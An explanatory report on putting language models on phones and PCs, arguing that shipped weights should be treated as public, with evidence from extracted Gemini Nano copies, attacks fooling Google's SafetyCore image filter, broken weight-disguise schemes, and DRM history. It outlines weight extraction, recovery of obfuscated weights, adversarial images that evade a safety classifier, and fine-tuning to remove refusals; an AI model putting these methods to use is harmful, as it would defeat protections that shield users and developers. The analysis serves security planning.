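# Shipping AI models to consumer devices: assuming the weights are public and choosing what to ship

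## What it means to put a model on a device

A language model is software that takes in text and produces more text. Almost everything it can do depends on one very large file of numbers, which its developer produces by training. On-device AI means putting that file on hardware the user owns (a phone, a laptop, the computer that runs a browser) and running the model there. In the more familiar arrangement, the file stays in a data centre, and the user's machine sends a request over a network and gets an answer. Apple, Google and Microsoft each do both, shipping some language models inside an operating system or browser and keeping other, usually larger, models on servers.

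The owner of a phone can inspect it, refuse its updates and try to copy what it stores, none of which they can do to a machine in someone else's data centre. A developer with several models therefore has to decide which to put on hardware it does not control. That decision depends largely on how well a device can hide a file from its owner and what a stranger could do with a copy of the model.

### Weights, inference and size

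The numbers in the file are the model's *weights*. During training, the developer runs a lot of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts these numbers to improve its predictions. Engineers also call them *parameters*, mostly when counting them, so a "3B model" has 3 billion parameters. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. The other things a working model needs are usually small and fairly standard. For instance, according to the *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026), the installed package for a model that runs on the phone software MNN contains the weights, a tokenizer (which cuts text into the short pieces, or tokens, that the model handles), a computation graph that sets the order of the arithmetic, and some configuration.

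*Inference* means running a trained model to get an output. Language models usually write one token at a time, and Awasthi and Awasthi (2026) point out in *metalSPARSE* that each token requires reading every weight from memory. On a laptop or phone, this makes memory speed the bottleneck. It also means that a device working on its own must have the weights available, in a form its processor can use, whenever the user makes a request.

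So size matters a good deal, and the arithmetic is simple:

$$\text{size in bytes} = \frac{\text{number of parameters} \times \text{bits per parameter}}{8}$$

A model with three billion parameters stored at 4 bits each takes up 12 billion bits, or 1.5 GB. At 16 bits each, a common precision for models that run on servers, it would take up 6 GB. Storing weights with fewer bits is called *quantization*. Every weight loses some precision, and the model loses some quality, though often not much.

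The formula gives a fairly close estimate for a real product. In October 2026 Microsoft announced a version of its coding model MAI Code 1.1 Flash that runs on Windows PCs, with 137 billion parameters at 3 bits each. That comes to about 51 GB. NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Takes AI Directly To PCs With New Coding Model* (2026) gives Microsoft's figure for memory use as around 53 GB. The difference is plausibly working memory, or some weights that Microsoft left at a higher precision.

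Developers quantize in two main ways. The first is to round the weights after training. Microsoft did this with Mu, a 330-million-parameter model for the Windows Settings menu, converting it to 8-bit and 16-bit integers, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft has introduced an AI agent to the Windows Settings menu*. The second is quantization-aware training, which imitates the rounding during training so that the model adapts to it. Apple used this method for a model of about 3 billion parameters, and the *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models Tech Report 2025* (2025) gives the precision as 2 bits. At 2 bits per weight, 3 billion parameters would take up 0.75 GB. That figure is rough, because a survey, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), disputes descriptions of Apple's scheme as a uniform 2 bits and calls it low-bit palettization instead (each weight becomes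 a short index into a table of shared values).

Parameter counts also need some care, because many newer models use only part of their weights, the *active parameters*, for any given request. Google's Gemma 4 family has two phone-sized models, E2B and E4B, where the "E" stands for "effective" and means that about 2 and 4 billion parameters are active. The Decoder's *Google's Gemma 4 puts free agentic AI on your phone* lists them at about 1.3 GB and 2.5 GB after quantization, while Android Authority's *I tested Google's upcoming Gemini Nano 4* (2026) lists them at 4.2 GB and 5.9 GB. The two outlets were probably looking at different quantizations, and the larger files also contain parameters that the "effective" count leaves out. Active parameters are the better guide to how fast a model runs, but a developer who ships the model hands over everything in the file.

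*Fine-tuning* is further training that changes an existing model's behaviour. It needs far less data and computing than the original training. A company might fine-tune a model to proofread, and somebody else might fine-tune the same model so that it stops refusing harmful requests. One method that takes little computing, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra weights that are added to them. Fine-tuning no longer requires a large computer. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026) describes doing it on the phone itself.

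### Three ways for a model to reach its users

In a *hosted service*, the weights stay on machines run by or for the developer, and the model is a *server-side model*. Users send requests and receive answers but never hold the weights. Some developers use another company's machines. Apple, for example, runs its most capable server model, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud, as an extension of Private Cloud Compute, the server system it built so that even Apple cannot read users' data. Even on another company's machines, the developer alone decides when the weights change, each change reaches every user at once, and the developer can withdraw the model by switching it off.

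An *on-device model* usually comes bundled with an operating system, a browser or an app. Every device gets a copy of the weights, so millions of people have them, though most never notice.

Phi Silica, on Windows, is an example of the operating-system version. It is a small model that runs on a PC's neural processing unit, or NPU (a chip for AI arithmetic). Microsoft's *Phi Silica platform card* says that apps can call it to generate text. Microsoft updates the model through Windows Update. Microsoft's *KB5124880* (2026), the notice for an August update, says that the new version will download and install automatically and that it replaces the previous one.

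Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025) describes how the browser handles its model, Gemini Nano. Chrome downloads the model only after a website or extension first calls a feature that needs it. It then runs a quick test of the graphics chip and downloads a larger variant (4 billion parameters in Google's example) or a smaller one (2 billion), falls back to the main processor, or downloads nothing if the machine is too weak. Chrome checks for a new version each time it starts. Each update is a complete new model, which Chrome switches to without interruption. Some features also need LoRA weights, and Chrome checks for new ones daily. The website that calls the model cannot control any of this or find out from its own code which version it is using.

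When a model comes with an app, the app's publisher takes the role of Microsoft or Google. It either includes the weights in the app or has the app download them, and it updates them like any other part of the product.

The biggest difference between a bundled model and a hosted one is the developer's ability to withdraw it. Chrome deletes Gemini Nano when free disk space runs low, when an employer's policy turns the feature off, or when a user has failed to meet the eligibility conditions for 30 days, and it may do so in the middle of a session. Chrome can update or delete only the copy it manages, not one that the device's owner has saved elsewhere. Google decides what the official copy contains, but anyone who has carried out an *extraction* (obtaining a usable copy of the weights without permission) can fine-tune that copy as they like.

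In an *open-weight release*, the developer publishes the weights on purpose. Google released Gemma 4 this way under the Apache 2.0 licence, and Shrivastava's *Google unveils Gemma 4 open models that can run on smartphones, PC* lists the public repositories that host it, including Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Anyone may keep the weights, change them and build them into a product. No one can withdraw them, because people who already have a copy can keep using and sharing it even if Google takes down its download page or releases a better version. The Decoder reports that, by Google's count, people have downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times.

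A developer can use more than one of these routes for the same weights. Microsoft's Aion Instruct, a 2.3-billion-parameter model, is now built into the Edge browser. *Microsoft Ships Aion Instruct, a 2.3B Open Model* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft has also published it on Hugging Face under the permissive MIT licence. Microsoft can replace the copy in Edge at any time, but it has no control over copies people download from Hugging Face.

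A single product can also use both on-device and cloud models. Windows Central's *Hello Hybrid intelligence PCs* describes Microsoft's "hybrid intelligence" features for Windows, which send some tasks to a model on the PC and others to the cloud. Someone using Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, may not know whether a given answer came from the PC or the cloud.

### On-device models as of December 2026

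Apple has had a language model of roughly 3 billion parameters on its devices since its first generation of foundation models in 2024 (Mendes, 2026, *Apple's new Foundation Models explained*). The third generation, from June 2026, has five models, two of which run on the device. AFM 3 Core is the new 3-billion-parameter model. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion parameters, but a phone can run it by keeping the full model in flash storage and loading only the part needed for each request. Core Advanced runs only on Apple's more capable hardware; MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple's Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced* mentions phones with 12 GB of memory. Apple says all five models run only on its devices and on Private Cloud Compute, and it offers none of them for download.

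On Android, the version of Google's Gemini Nano varies by phone. The Pixel 10 and Samsung's Galaxy S26 have the third version. The fourth comes in two variants, Fast and Full, which 9to5Google's *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year* traces to the open-weight Gemma 4 E2B and E4B. Li (2026), in *Gemini Intelligence requires Gemini Nano 3, Google lists first Nano 4 phones*, reports that Google listed the first phones for it in August, after the Pixel 11 launch. Keverenge (2026), in *Want Google's smartest Gemini features?*, counts seven, four in the Pixel 11 series and three Samsung foldables. But in November 石井 (2026), in *Pixel 11「Gemini Nano 4（プレビュー）」ついに展開*, still described a setting for trying Nano 4 on the Pixel 11 as a developer preview, so some features on the listed phones may not be running on the new model yet.

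Microsoft is replacing the on-device models in Windows and Edge with a new one, Aion Instruct. Windows 11 uses Phi Silica, which has 3.3 billion parameters, for writing and summary features. Phi Silica first ran only on Copilot+ PCs, which are Windows machines with a fast NPU. In June 2026, Microsoft also opened it to app developers on ordinary Nvidia graphics cards as old as the GeForce RTX 30 series, according to Clubic's *Des RTX Spark à la RTX 3060*. In November, Microsoft published its plan to move Windows from Phi Silica to Aion Instruct (Al-Joundi, 2026, *Microsoft Aion Instruct*). Edge has already switched from the older Phi-4-mini, which has 4 billion parameters. When Aion Instruct was in preview in June, Microsoft (2026) explained that Phi-4-mini's hardware demands had kept it off many machines, whereas Aion Instruct can run even on computers without a graphics processor.

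| Model | Parameters | Host product | Does the developer publish the weights? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | 3 billion | Apple Intelligence | No | Apple |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | 20 billion, of which 1–4 billion active | Apple Intelligence, on the most capable devices | No | Apple |
| Gemini Nano 4 Fast and Full | About 2 and 4 billion "effective" | Android, on seven listed phones | Not as Gemini Nano; the Gemma 4 models beneath it are open-weight | 9to5Google |
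| Gemini Nano in Chrome | 2 or 4 billion, depending on the machine (2025 figures) | Chrome | Not as Gemini Nano | Google |
| Phi Silica | 3.3 billion | Windows 11 | None reported | Clubic |
| Aion Instruct | 2.3 billion | Edge, with Windows to follow | Yes, under the MIT licence | Faisal |
| Mu | 330 million | Windows Settings, on Copilot+ PCs | None reported | The Decoder |
| MAI Code 1.1 Flash | 137 billion | Windows PCs with enough memory | None reported | NDTV Profit |

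Most of these models are small because device hardware is limited. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* puts the practical limit for flagship phones in 2026 at roughly 4 billion parameters with 4-bit quantization, which take up 2 GB by the formula above. PCs have more room, and MAI Code 1.1 Flash is more than thirty times that size.

A model's size does not determine who gets its weights, though. Microsoft's Aion 1.0 Plan is a larger relative of Aion Instruct, with 14 billion parameters. When Microsoft announced the two models in June, it planned to ship Plan inside Windows and promised open weights only for Instruct, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Microsoft Announces Aion 1.0, The On-Device SLM Family Built Into Windows* (2026). If Microsoft keeps to that, Plan's weights will be on its customers' disks without Microsoft having published them. The same is already true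 of Phi Silica, Mu and both of Apple's on-device models.

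## Why weights on consumer devices should be assumed public

Google already treats the weights of its smallest language models as public. In Y Combinator's interview *Demis Hassabis*, the head of Google DeepMind says the models it builds for Android, glasses and robots are "vulnerable anyway" once they are on devices, so they "might as well be actually fully open". He has other reasons for publishing them, including a wish for Western open models that can compete with Chinese ones, and he offers no evidence that the models are vulnerable. But his reasoning applies just as well to the models that Apple and Microsoft ship without publishing. The argument has five premises.

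### The premises

A laptop's owner controls the hardware and can take as long as they like to copy a model from it, without having to get past security staff as an intruder in a data centre would. Phones give their owners less freedom because the manufacturer limits what software on them can do, and some ways of copying a model need privileged access that ordinary users lack.

The processor must read the weights whenever the model runs. Encryption protects the file in storage, but the device must decrypt it before use, so a device that can run the model offline holds both the encrypted file and the means to decrypt it. *SoK* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on copying models from devices, describes Samsung's Knox and Apple's Core ML as working this way. The app ships with an encrypted model, and the phone decrypts it in memory when inference starts. Some cryptographic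 methods can compute on numbers without decrypting them, but *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) says they require orders of magnitude more computation than ordinary inference, which rules them out for a chatbot on a phone.

Many devices hold the same weights, so an attacker can target the least secure one. Chrome picks from a few variants of Gemini Nano to suit the machine, but many machines share each variant. If an old phone has a security flaw that newer phones lack, and both run the same model, the attacker can extract the weights from the old phone.

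Copying a model from a device may take rare skills, but once one person has done it and shared the copy, anyone can download it. Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) point out in *Breaking SafetyCore* that developers run their models on a small number of inference engines, most of them open source, which all use a limited set of standard operations. A copied model will therefore usually run elsewhere without much trouble.

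Once a copy of the weights is published, nobody can recall it. As with an open-weight release, an update reaches only the official version. If the developer later learns that the model can do something dangerous, the developer can't fix or withdraw the copies already published.

If all five premises hold, a single success by a single owner makes the weights public for good.

### What hardware protection changes

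A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a part of a chip meant to keep code and data hidden even from the machine's owner. It weakens the first two premises. The owner still has the device, and the processor can still read the protected memory, but software the owner installs cannot. If the entire model ran inside a TEE, an attacker would have to defeat the chip or infer the weights from external signals such as its timing, power use or electromagnetic emissions. Nayan and colleagues found many published attacks of the second type but doubted that most were practical. They tried two. One failed on the real-world models they had collected, and they could not run the other because it supported only outdated hardware.

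Language models are hard to fit into a TEE. Both the 2024 review and *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) explain that TEEs on phones and PCs are slow and have little memory. Some graphics chips, including Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips for data centres, extend the protected area to cover the heavy arithmetic, but Zhou and colleagues note that many commodity devices still lack this protection. On those devices, most of the computation happens where the owner can see it.

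Hardware protection weakens the remaining premises much less. A developer can encrypt the file differently for every device, but the weights are identical after decryption. The developer could also change the weights slightly on each device so that a leaked copy can be traced to its source. According to Yang and colleagues, similar hidden marks have survived ordinary fine-tuning in tests but come with no strong guarantee against someone trying to remove them. Another approach makes a stolen model malfunction unless it receives a secret token. Tracing might deter a few people, and a token adds work for the first attacker, but neither recovers a leaked copy.

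### How likely is one success?

Suppose that N skilled people each try to extract a model, that each succeeds with probability p, and that the attempts are independent. All of them fail with probability (1−p) multiplied by itself N times, so

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-p)^N$$

If p is 1% and N is 300, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 4.9%, so the model has about a 95% chance of leaking. Reaching 95% takes around 3/p attempts. If p were 0.1%, that would be about 3,000 attempts, and 300 would give only a 26% chance of a leak. These inputs are illustrative, but the formula shows that a protection that defeats 99 out of 100 attackers can be a poor one for a file that only has to leak once.

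The attempts probably aren't independent, though, because the attackers are all working on the same protection, which either has a flaw that skilled people can find or doesn't. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the design is sound and every attempt fails, and a 10% chance that it is flawed and each attempt succeeds 10% of the time. The average success rate per attempt is still 1%, but the chance of a leak after 300 attempts is only about 10%, because no number of attempts will break a sound design. If the design is flawed, the first 30 attempts have about a 96% chance of causing a leak, so the other 270 add little.

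Uncertainty about a p that all attackers share always makes at least one success less likely than the simple formula gives for the same average p, because $(1-p)^N$ is a convex function of p. The 95% figure is therefore too high if attackers share one unknown obstacle.

Earlier attempts may also make later ones much more likely to succeed, because attackers publish tools and results, including partial ones. A sound design can become flawed when somebody discovers a new weakness in the phone's operating system or chip. The developer can patch devices against that weakness, but an attacker may have kept an unpatched phone with the model on it.

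The most important question is therefore how likely a given protection is to have a findable flaw, not how many attackers there are. Answering it requires looking at what has happened to real models and protections.

### Gemini Nano and SafetyCore

In mid-2024 Google was testing Gemini Nano in Chrome Canary, the experimental version of its browser. Willison (2024), in *Chrome Prompt Playground*, describes switching on the feature, waiting for a file of about 1.7 GB to download, and finding it among the browser's files on his computer. Two other people, wave-on-discord in *gemini-nano* and oongaboongahacker in *Gemini-Nano*, each posted the weights on Hugging Face as a 1.78 GB file. A note titled *gemini nano extracted from chrome* reports that the model loads in MediaPipe, Google's publicly available software for running models.

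Others then built on these copies. *Gemini Nano Safetensors* converts the weights into a format that more software can read. The conversion took seven hours and twenty minutes on a machine with 32 GB of memory, and its page lists 3.24 billion parameters. At 1.78 GB, that is about 4.4 bits per parameter, as expected from 4-bit quantization with some parts kept at a higher precision. Someone else used that conversion to make *Gemini Nano from Chrome Canary 128.0.6557.0*, which was meant to adapt the model to other AI libraries, without needing to extract anything from Chrome. Its maker did not know what licence applied.

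The case is good evidence that one copy can supply everyone and that copies persist. The second of the two 1.78 GB files was still on Hugging Face nine months after its upload, though Google may simply never have asked for its removal. The case is weak evidence about protection, because there is no sign that anyone had to defeat any protection to get the weights. Google continued to put weights on users' devices afterwards. In May 2026, The Verge's *Chrome's AI features may be hogging 4GB of your computer storage* (2026) reported that Chrome was placing a 4 GB file of Gemini Nano's weights in a folder on users' computers.

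SafetyCore shows what someone can do with a copied model besides running it. Google introduced this Android service in November 2024 to detect sensitive images without sending them off the phone. Google Messages uses it to blur nudity and show a warning. Guyomard and colleagues at the company Skyld AI looked through the files the service had downloaded to a Pixel 6 and found its image classifier there, unencrypted.

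The classifier's weights were 8-bit integers, which posed a small obstacle. The usual way of working out how to fool a classifier is to calculate how its output responds to tiny changes in the image, and that calculation needs ordinary decimal numbers. But a quantized model has to carry the information needed to interpret its integers. If $w_q$ is a stored integer, $s$ the scale factor and $z$ the integer that stands for zero, then the original weight is approximately

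$$w \approx s\,(w_q - z)$$

The researchers rebuilt an approximate decimal version of the model and saw no significant difference in its behaviour. Quantization, they conclude, offers no security.

The researchers used the rebuilt model to make small changes to three harmless images so that the classifier would label them explicit. When they sent the images to an Android phone, Google Messages blurred all three. They say the same method also works in reverse and can keep explicit images from being blurred, but for ethical reasons they do not demonstrate this. They also say that every Android device has the same classifier, so an image misclassified on one phone should be misclassified on all of them.

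The published demonstration therefore covers only the harmless direction, on one phone and one version of the service. A new version of the classifier might also resist images made for the old one. Language models are harder to attack this way because a word, unlike a pixel, can't be changed by a tiny amount. The result still matters for any developer who wants to put a safety filter on the device, because someone who holds the filter can privately test as many attempts against it as they like before using one on another person.

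### Extraction in research and in practice

Neither of those models had much protection. Nayan and colleagues studied how common this is and how well extraction works on protected models. They collected about 210,000 Android app packages from 2020 onwards and found 16,500 models in them, roughly 3,000 of them distinct. A tool that unpacks apps and looks for readable models recovered 33.8% of the distinct models and 48.8% of all the models. The second figure is higher because many apps reuse the same unprotected models. The success rate rose over time, even though defences had become easier to get.

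Encrypted models were much harder to extract. A published method can capture a model from memory after the app has decrypted it, and in earlier work it had recovered models with three layers of encryption. Nayan and colleagues found 27 distinct encrypted models in formats the method could handle, picked ten at random, and failed to get a complete, usable copy of any. Some apps resisted inspection or never ran the model. Others required a phone number from a particular country or a local bank account to access the feature that used the model.

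This is probably the best evidence against the view that every model on a device is as good as public. But zero successes in ten attempts doesn't rule out a substantial success rate. If the true rate were 25%, ten failures in a row would still happen more than 5% of the time. The obstacles also apply more to banking apps than to models built into an operating system, because anyone who owns a suitable phone or PC can run its built-in model whenever they want, without opening a bank account.

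The review describes this type of attack as hard to carry out on a large scale, but that applies to someone who wants to collect models from many apps, for whom hours of manual work on each app are a serious problem. The maker of a widely used phone or browser has to protect one model, and many people might each spend weeks attacking it.

The review's authors support encryption and consider even traditional methods highly effective against large-scale extraction. Decrypting a 1 MB file on a Pixel 6 took 0.02 seconds. The authors also note that encryption has weaknesses, since earlier researchers had found apps that shipped the decryption key in the same package as the model.

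### Weights released in disguise

Another approach is to release a version of the weights that works but does not reveal the originals. A developer could then distribute the model freely and still control the version that runs fast or that people can fine-tune. Yang and colleagues examined whether such schemes work as claimed, and began by defining what would count as success.

Their most basic test is a game. The developer trains a model with weights $W$, transforms them into a released version $W'$, and gives $W'$ to an attacker, who produces a guess $W^*$. The scheme passes if, for every attacker with realistic computing power,

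$$\Pr[W^* \text{ matches } W] \le \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is negligibly small and "matches" allows for tiny numerical differences. Two tougher tests ask whether an attacker can get the model's answers more cheaply than the released version allows, and whether an attacker who sees two sets of original weights can tell which of them produced $W'$. Passing the basic test isn't worth a great deal, since an attacker may do plenty of damage without exact weights. Failing it is bad, because a scheme that fails it generally fails the other two.

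They then applied the test to TaylorMLP, a 2024 scheme that replaces some of a language model's weights with the coefficients of a mathematical series. The released version gives nearly the same answers as the original but runs up to eight times more slowly, which is intended to discourage abuse. TaylorMLP failed the test because the coefficients contained enough information to solve for the original weights. On six models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters, the researchers recovered 99.76% to 100% of the protected weights, counting a weight as recovered if it was within 1% of the true value. Recovering the largest model's protected weights took under ten minutes on an ordinary processor and cost about $0.22.

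TaylorMLP is only one scheme, and its failure does not show that a secure one is impossible. The argument that it fails the test of low-compute answers also has a small gap. The proof assumes that recovering the weights takes less compute than a single run of the slow version, which is unlikely for an attack that takes minutes. In practice this makes little difference, since the attacker has to recover the weights only once and can then run the fast model indefinitely.

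The paper also points out that a developer who has released a model under any on-device protection scheme cannot move those copies to a better scheme after someone breaks the first. An attacker can save the protected file today and wait, so the protection has to withstand everything people discover for as long as the weights matter.

Zhou and colleagues studied schemes in which a trusted execution environment (TEE) handles the light parts of the computation and leaves the large matrix multiplications to the ordinary graphics chip. Because the device's owner can observe that chip, the TEE disguises each weight matrix before sending it there and corrects the result afterwards.

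An example shows why this is difficult. Let $X$ be the input to a layer and $W$ its weights. The device needs to compute $XW$. The TEE could add a matrix $R$ of random numbers to $W$, have the graphics chip compute $X(W+R)$, and subtract $XR$. That hides $W$ very well, but the TEE has to compute $XR$ itself, which takes as long as computing $XW$, so using the graphics chip saves no time. A practical disguise needs enough structure for the TEE to undo it quickly, and an attacker can exploit that structure.

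Researchers had published various disguises of this kind. Zhou and colleagues show that the ones in seven leading schemes all come down to four operations: adding a matrix that is mostly zeros (S), adding a matrix built from a few repeated patterns (L), rescaling the columns (D) and shuffling them (Π). Any combination of the four that is cheap enough to use has the form

$$\widetilde{W} = (W + S + L)\,D\,\Pi$$

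None of the four mixes the columns of $W$ with one another, and the researchers built an attack that exploits this shared weakness. The attack also uses the public model the developer started from, which the attacker has to identify, and training data totaling at most 1% of the original amount.

They tried the attack on five published schemes and on the general form above, using four models and four tasks. An attacker with only the public model and the training data reached an average accuracy of 62.5%, and one with the undisguised weights reached 91.1%. The attack on the disguised weights averaged about 90%, so the disguises made almost no difference. Three of the broken schemes had appeared at leading security and machine-learning conferences in 2025.

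Many of these schemes regularly change the random numbers used to disguise the weights, so that an attacker cannot build up information about a fixed disguise. This can instead make the weights easier to recover, because the weights themselves stay the same and the attacker can compare several disguised versions of them.

The experiments tested only models with up to 1.54 billion parameters, about half as many as Phi Silica or Apple's smaller on-device model. The tasks were all classification, such as judging whether a film review is positive, so the results do not show how well a recovered model would write. The most important restriction is that recovery requires a public starting model. Gemini Nano 4 seems to have one, since Google also publishes the Gemma 4 models it comes from, but Apple has not published a base for its on-device models.

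Zhou and colleagues also propose a stronger disguise that does mix columns and rows. It reduced their own attack to 62.2%, about the same as having no access to the weights. They do not claim it is secure in general, because they did not adapt the attack to the new defence, and earlier schemes also looked safe until somebody designed an attack for them. The disguise is also slow. In their prototype, one block of a 110-million-parameter model took about 903 milliseconds, with around 5 spent on the graphics chip's arithmetic and the rest on disguising, moving and correcting numbers. The prototype was written for measurement and a product would be faster, but someone typing to an assistant would notice even a small fraction of that slowdown.

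### Cost, delay and lack of interest

None of these cases involves Apple's or Microsoft's current models, and a skeptic could accept all this evidence and still think most on-device models will stay private in practice.

Known attacks on model weights have cost little so far. Copying Gemini Nano took an ordinary computer, and undoing TaylorMLP cost less than a dollar. High costs can protect weights when attackers really do need a laboratory. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the expected cost of the first success is c/p, so an attack that needs $20,000 of laboratory time and works once in a hundred tries would cost $2 million on average. Nobody would pay that for a three-billion-parameter model when similar ones are free. But some attackers have motives other than money. Hobbyists posted Gemini Nano apparently out of curiosity, and security researchers break protections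 because it's their job. Once anyone has extracted the weights, further copies are free.

A better objection is that protection can delay theft. Hassabis says that Google expects the abilities of its leading models to reach very small ones within six months to a year. If rivals and open-weight developers move at anything like that speed, a protection that holds for a year may last for most of the time in which the weights are worth stealing. It may also last for most of the time in which a leak would add certain risks, since a leak adds little danger once people can download an equally capable model. But a developer can't choose how long the protection will hold and may not find out when it fails, because someone can copy a model from their own laptop without contacting the developer or telling anyone. Film and game companies have also long paid for protection that only delays piracy, but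 they can see when pirated copies appear.

Hardly anyone may want a leaked model, but that would reduce the harm a leak does much more than the chance of one, because a leak needs only one interested person. The Gemini Nano copies support the idea of low demand to some degree. The converted version had seven downloads in a month, the one built from it had five, and the most popular repository had only 102 likes. Small models are easy to replace, so there's little reason to look for a leaked one. Demand also depends on the model. A spammer who wants to get past an image filter needs that exact filter and has good reason to keep quiet about having it. A 137-billion-parameter coding model on a PC is also a more attractive target than a model that helps people find a Windows setting.

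### A forecast and a planning rule

Planning as if a model has leaked can be a good rule for making decisions even if the model never leaks. This is different from predicting that it will leak, and for many models the evidence doesn't justify much confidence in that prediction. Gemini Nano and SafetyCore did leak, but an encrypted model in an obscure banking app may well never leak, and it's hard to say for a model on a recent phone with good hardware protection.

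Let B be the benefit of shipping a model, H the harm if its weights became public, and q the probability that they do. On a simple expected-value view, the developer should ship if B is greater than qH. The rule of assuming the weights are public sets q to 1, so it changes the decision only when B is between qH and H. That range is tiny when q is 95%, but it covers most values below H when q is 10%, and a developer who follows the rule will then keep some useful models off devices even though they would probably have caused no harm there.

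So the rule has a drawback, and whether to accept it depends on how far one can trust a low estimate of q. Anyone who makes such an estimate is in effect predicting that nobody will find a flaw in the protection while the weights still matter. Conference reviewers accepted three schemes in 2025 that a single attack had broken by September 2026, and TaylorMLP lasted about a year. A developer who wrongly assumes a leak loses some time but can still ship the model later, while one who wrongly assumes secrecy cannot make the weights secret again. That difference ought to count for a lot when a model's release could do serious harm. For a small model that proofreads emails, H is so low that both approaches lead to the same decision.

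The rule requires a developer to judge a model by what strangers could do with its weights, including after fine-tuning, and to keep out of them anything it could not accept being posted on Hugging Face. This applies even if the law forbids copying the weights, because a court order cannot remove the copies on other people's disks. The developer can still encrypt its files, which takes little effort, stops bulk copying, and may delay a leak by a useful amount. It also doesn't have to publish anything, so Google's decision to open its smallest models goes further than the rule requires.

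## What copy protection for films and games shows about hidden model weights

Film studios and game publishers have sold encrypted files to the public since the 1990s, so they have had much longer than AI developers to learn what happens to those files. They use *digital rights management*, or DRM. A studio encrypts a film and licenses the decryption keys to companies that make players. These companies have to hide the keys inside their players, which decrypt the film when someone watches it.

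The customer who owns the player is also the person most likely to copy the film. *A First Look at Digital Rights Management Systems* (Rafi, Shepherd and Markantonakis, 2023) points out that DRM designers therefore have to treat legitimate users as potential adversaries. An attacker may not need the decryption key. The paper describes a 2013 tool that worked on Amazon, Hulu, Netflix and Spotify by following data through a computer's memory during playback, finding where the decrypted version appeared, and copying it. Encrypted models on phones are vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

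### DVDs and Blu-ray discs

The major studios adopted the Content Scramble System (CSS) in 1996 and began selling DVDs in early 1997. According to *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes* (S.D.N.Y. 2000), a decision by a federal court in New York, Jon Johansen, a fifteen-year-old in Norway, and two people he had met online broke CSS in late September 1999. They reverse engineered a licensed player, found the algorithm and keys, and wrote a program called DeCSS. An expert witness used DeCSS to copy *Sleepless in Seattle* from a shop-bought disc in 20 to 45 minutes.

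The studios sent letters to websites that hosted the program, and in January 2000 they sued the publisher of a hacker magazine, *2600*. They won, and an appeals court upheld the ruling, according to the Berkman Center. But by July 2000 the magazine's list of other sites offering DeCSS had grown to nearly five hundred. The trial judge compared the program's release to printing a bank vault's combination in a national newspaper. He said a bank could change its combination much more easily than the studios could replace CSS, because a new system might not work on the players people already owned.

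HD DVD and Blu-ray used a newer system, AACS, that was supposed to solve this problem. If someone extracted a player's keys, the studios could make new discs that those keys couldn't decrypt. *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007), a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), describes the first attempt to do this. Hackers had been publishing keys to individual films since around the end of 2006, and in February 2007 one of them published a key that, CITP reported, could apparently decrypt every disc then on the market. The first discs designed to block the leaked keys weren't due in shops until late May, partly because player manufacturers were contractually entitled to ninety days' notice.

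SlySoft was selling software that could copy the new discs before they reached the shops. It had apparently extracted a key from a different player and kept it secret until the studios had blocked all the others. The studios could block that key too, but only on discs made after another ninety days, and SlySoft might have had more keys in reserve. Blocking keys also inconvenienced paying customers. Fox News (2015) reports that users of one company's player software had to install a patch to keep playing high-definition discs.

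### Streaming

A streaming service can send the key to the player on request instead of storing it there in advance. With Google's Widevine, which Netflix, Disney+ and many others use, the device receives the film as encrypted segments and requests the key from a licence server. The server checks the player and sends the key in encrypted form.

Widevine has three security levels. At the lowest, L3, software alone protects the key and the decrypted video. At the highest, L1, both stay inside a trusted execution environment. *Exploring Widevine for Fun and Profit* (2022) explains that only L1 devices get video in high definition or above.

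Researchers have broken L3 several times. One announced a break in January 2019, and KrebsOnSecurity's *Google Mending Another Crack in Widevine* (2020) reports that Tomer Hadad, another researcher, published a working browser extension the following year. Google said it would update the software. Hadad replied that any software-only protection would inevitably have this flaw, which was also why L3 did not offer the best quality. In 2022, other researchers extracted the main L3 secret from an old device, but they too got only low-quality video.

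L1 is stronger but can still be broken. Rafi and colleagues cite a researcher who recovered L1 keys from the protected area of a Qualcomm chip. In 2025, someone published certificates for Microsoft's rival system, including its hardware level, according to Red Hot Cyber's *PlayReady Certificate Leak Forces Microsoft to Step In to Protect Streaming* (2025). Most of the apps one team examined used the same content key for every viewer of a given film, so an attacker who gets the key from one device can unlock everyone's copy.

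### Games

Denuvo, the best-known protection for PC games, first appeared with *FIFA 15* in 2014. It adds checks throughout a game's code that take a long time to find and remove, and publishers mostly want it to last through the first weeks of sales. William Volckmann of the University of North Carolina studied 86 Denuvo games to estimate how much revenue a crack costs. Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* reports that he found a loss of about 20% for a crack in the first week and about 5% for one after six weeks. These percentages are approximate because he had to estimate sales from user reviews and player counts. After twelve weeks, according to heise's *Games*, he found that games earned so little that publishers could drop the protection with minimal losses. Publishers seem to think similarly. Square Enix often removes Denuvo about six months after release, according to InternetUA's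 *Система Denuvo тріщить по швах* (2026).

For most of a decade, Denuvo often provided that delay. In early 2026, pirates began using a hypervisor, software that runs beneath the operating system, to intercept Denuvo's checks and return false answers. This was far less work than removing the checks. TorrentFreak's *Game Pirates Beat Denuvo with Hypervisor Bypasses* reports that a bypassed copy of *Resident Evil Requiem* appeared within hours of release. A full crack, which removes the protection, took 41 days. Before long, Maruccia could find no Denuvo game on PC without a crack or a bypass (*Denuvo may have reached the end*).

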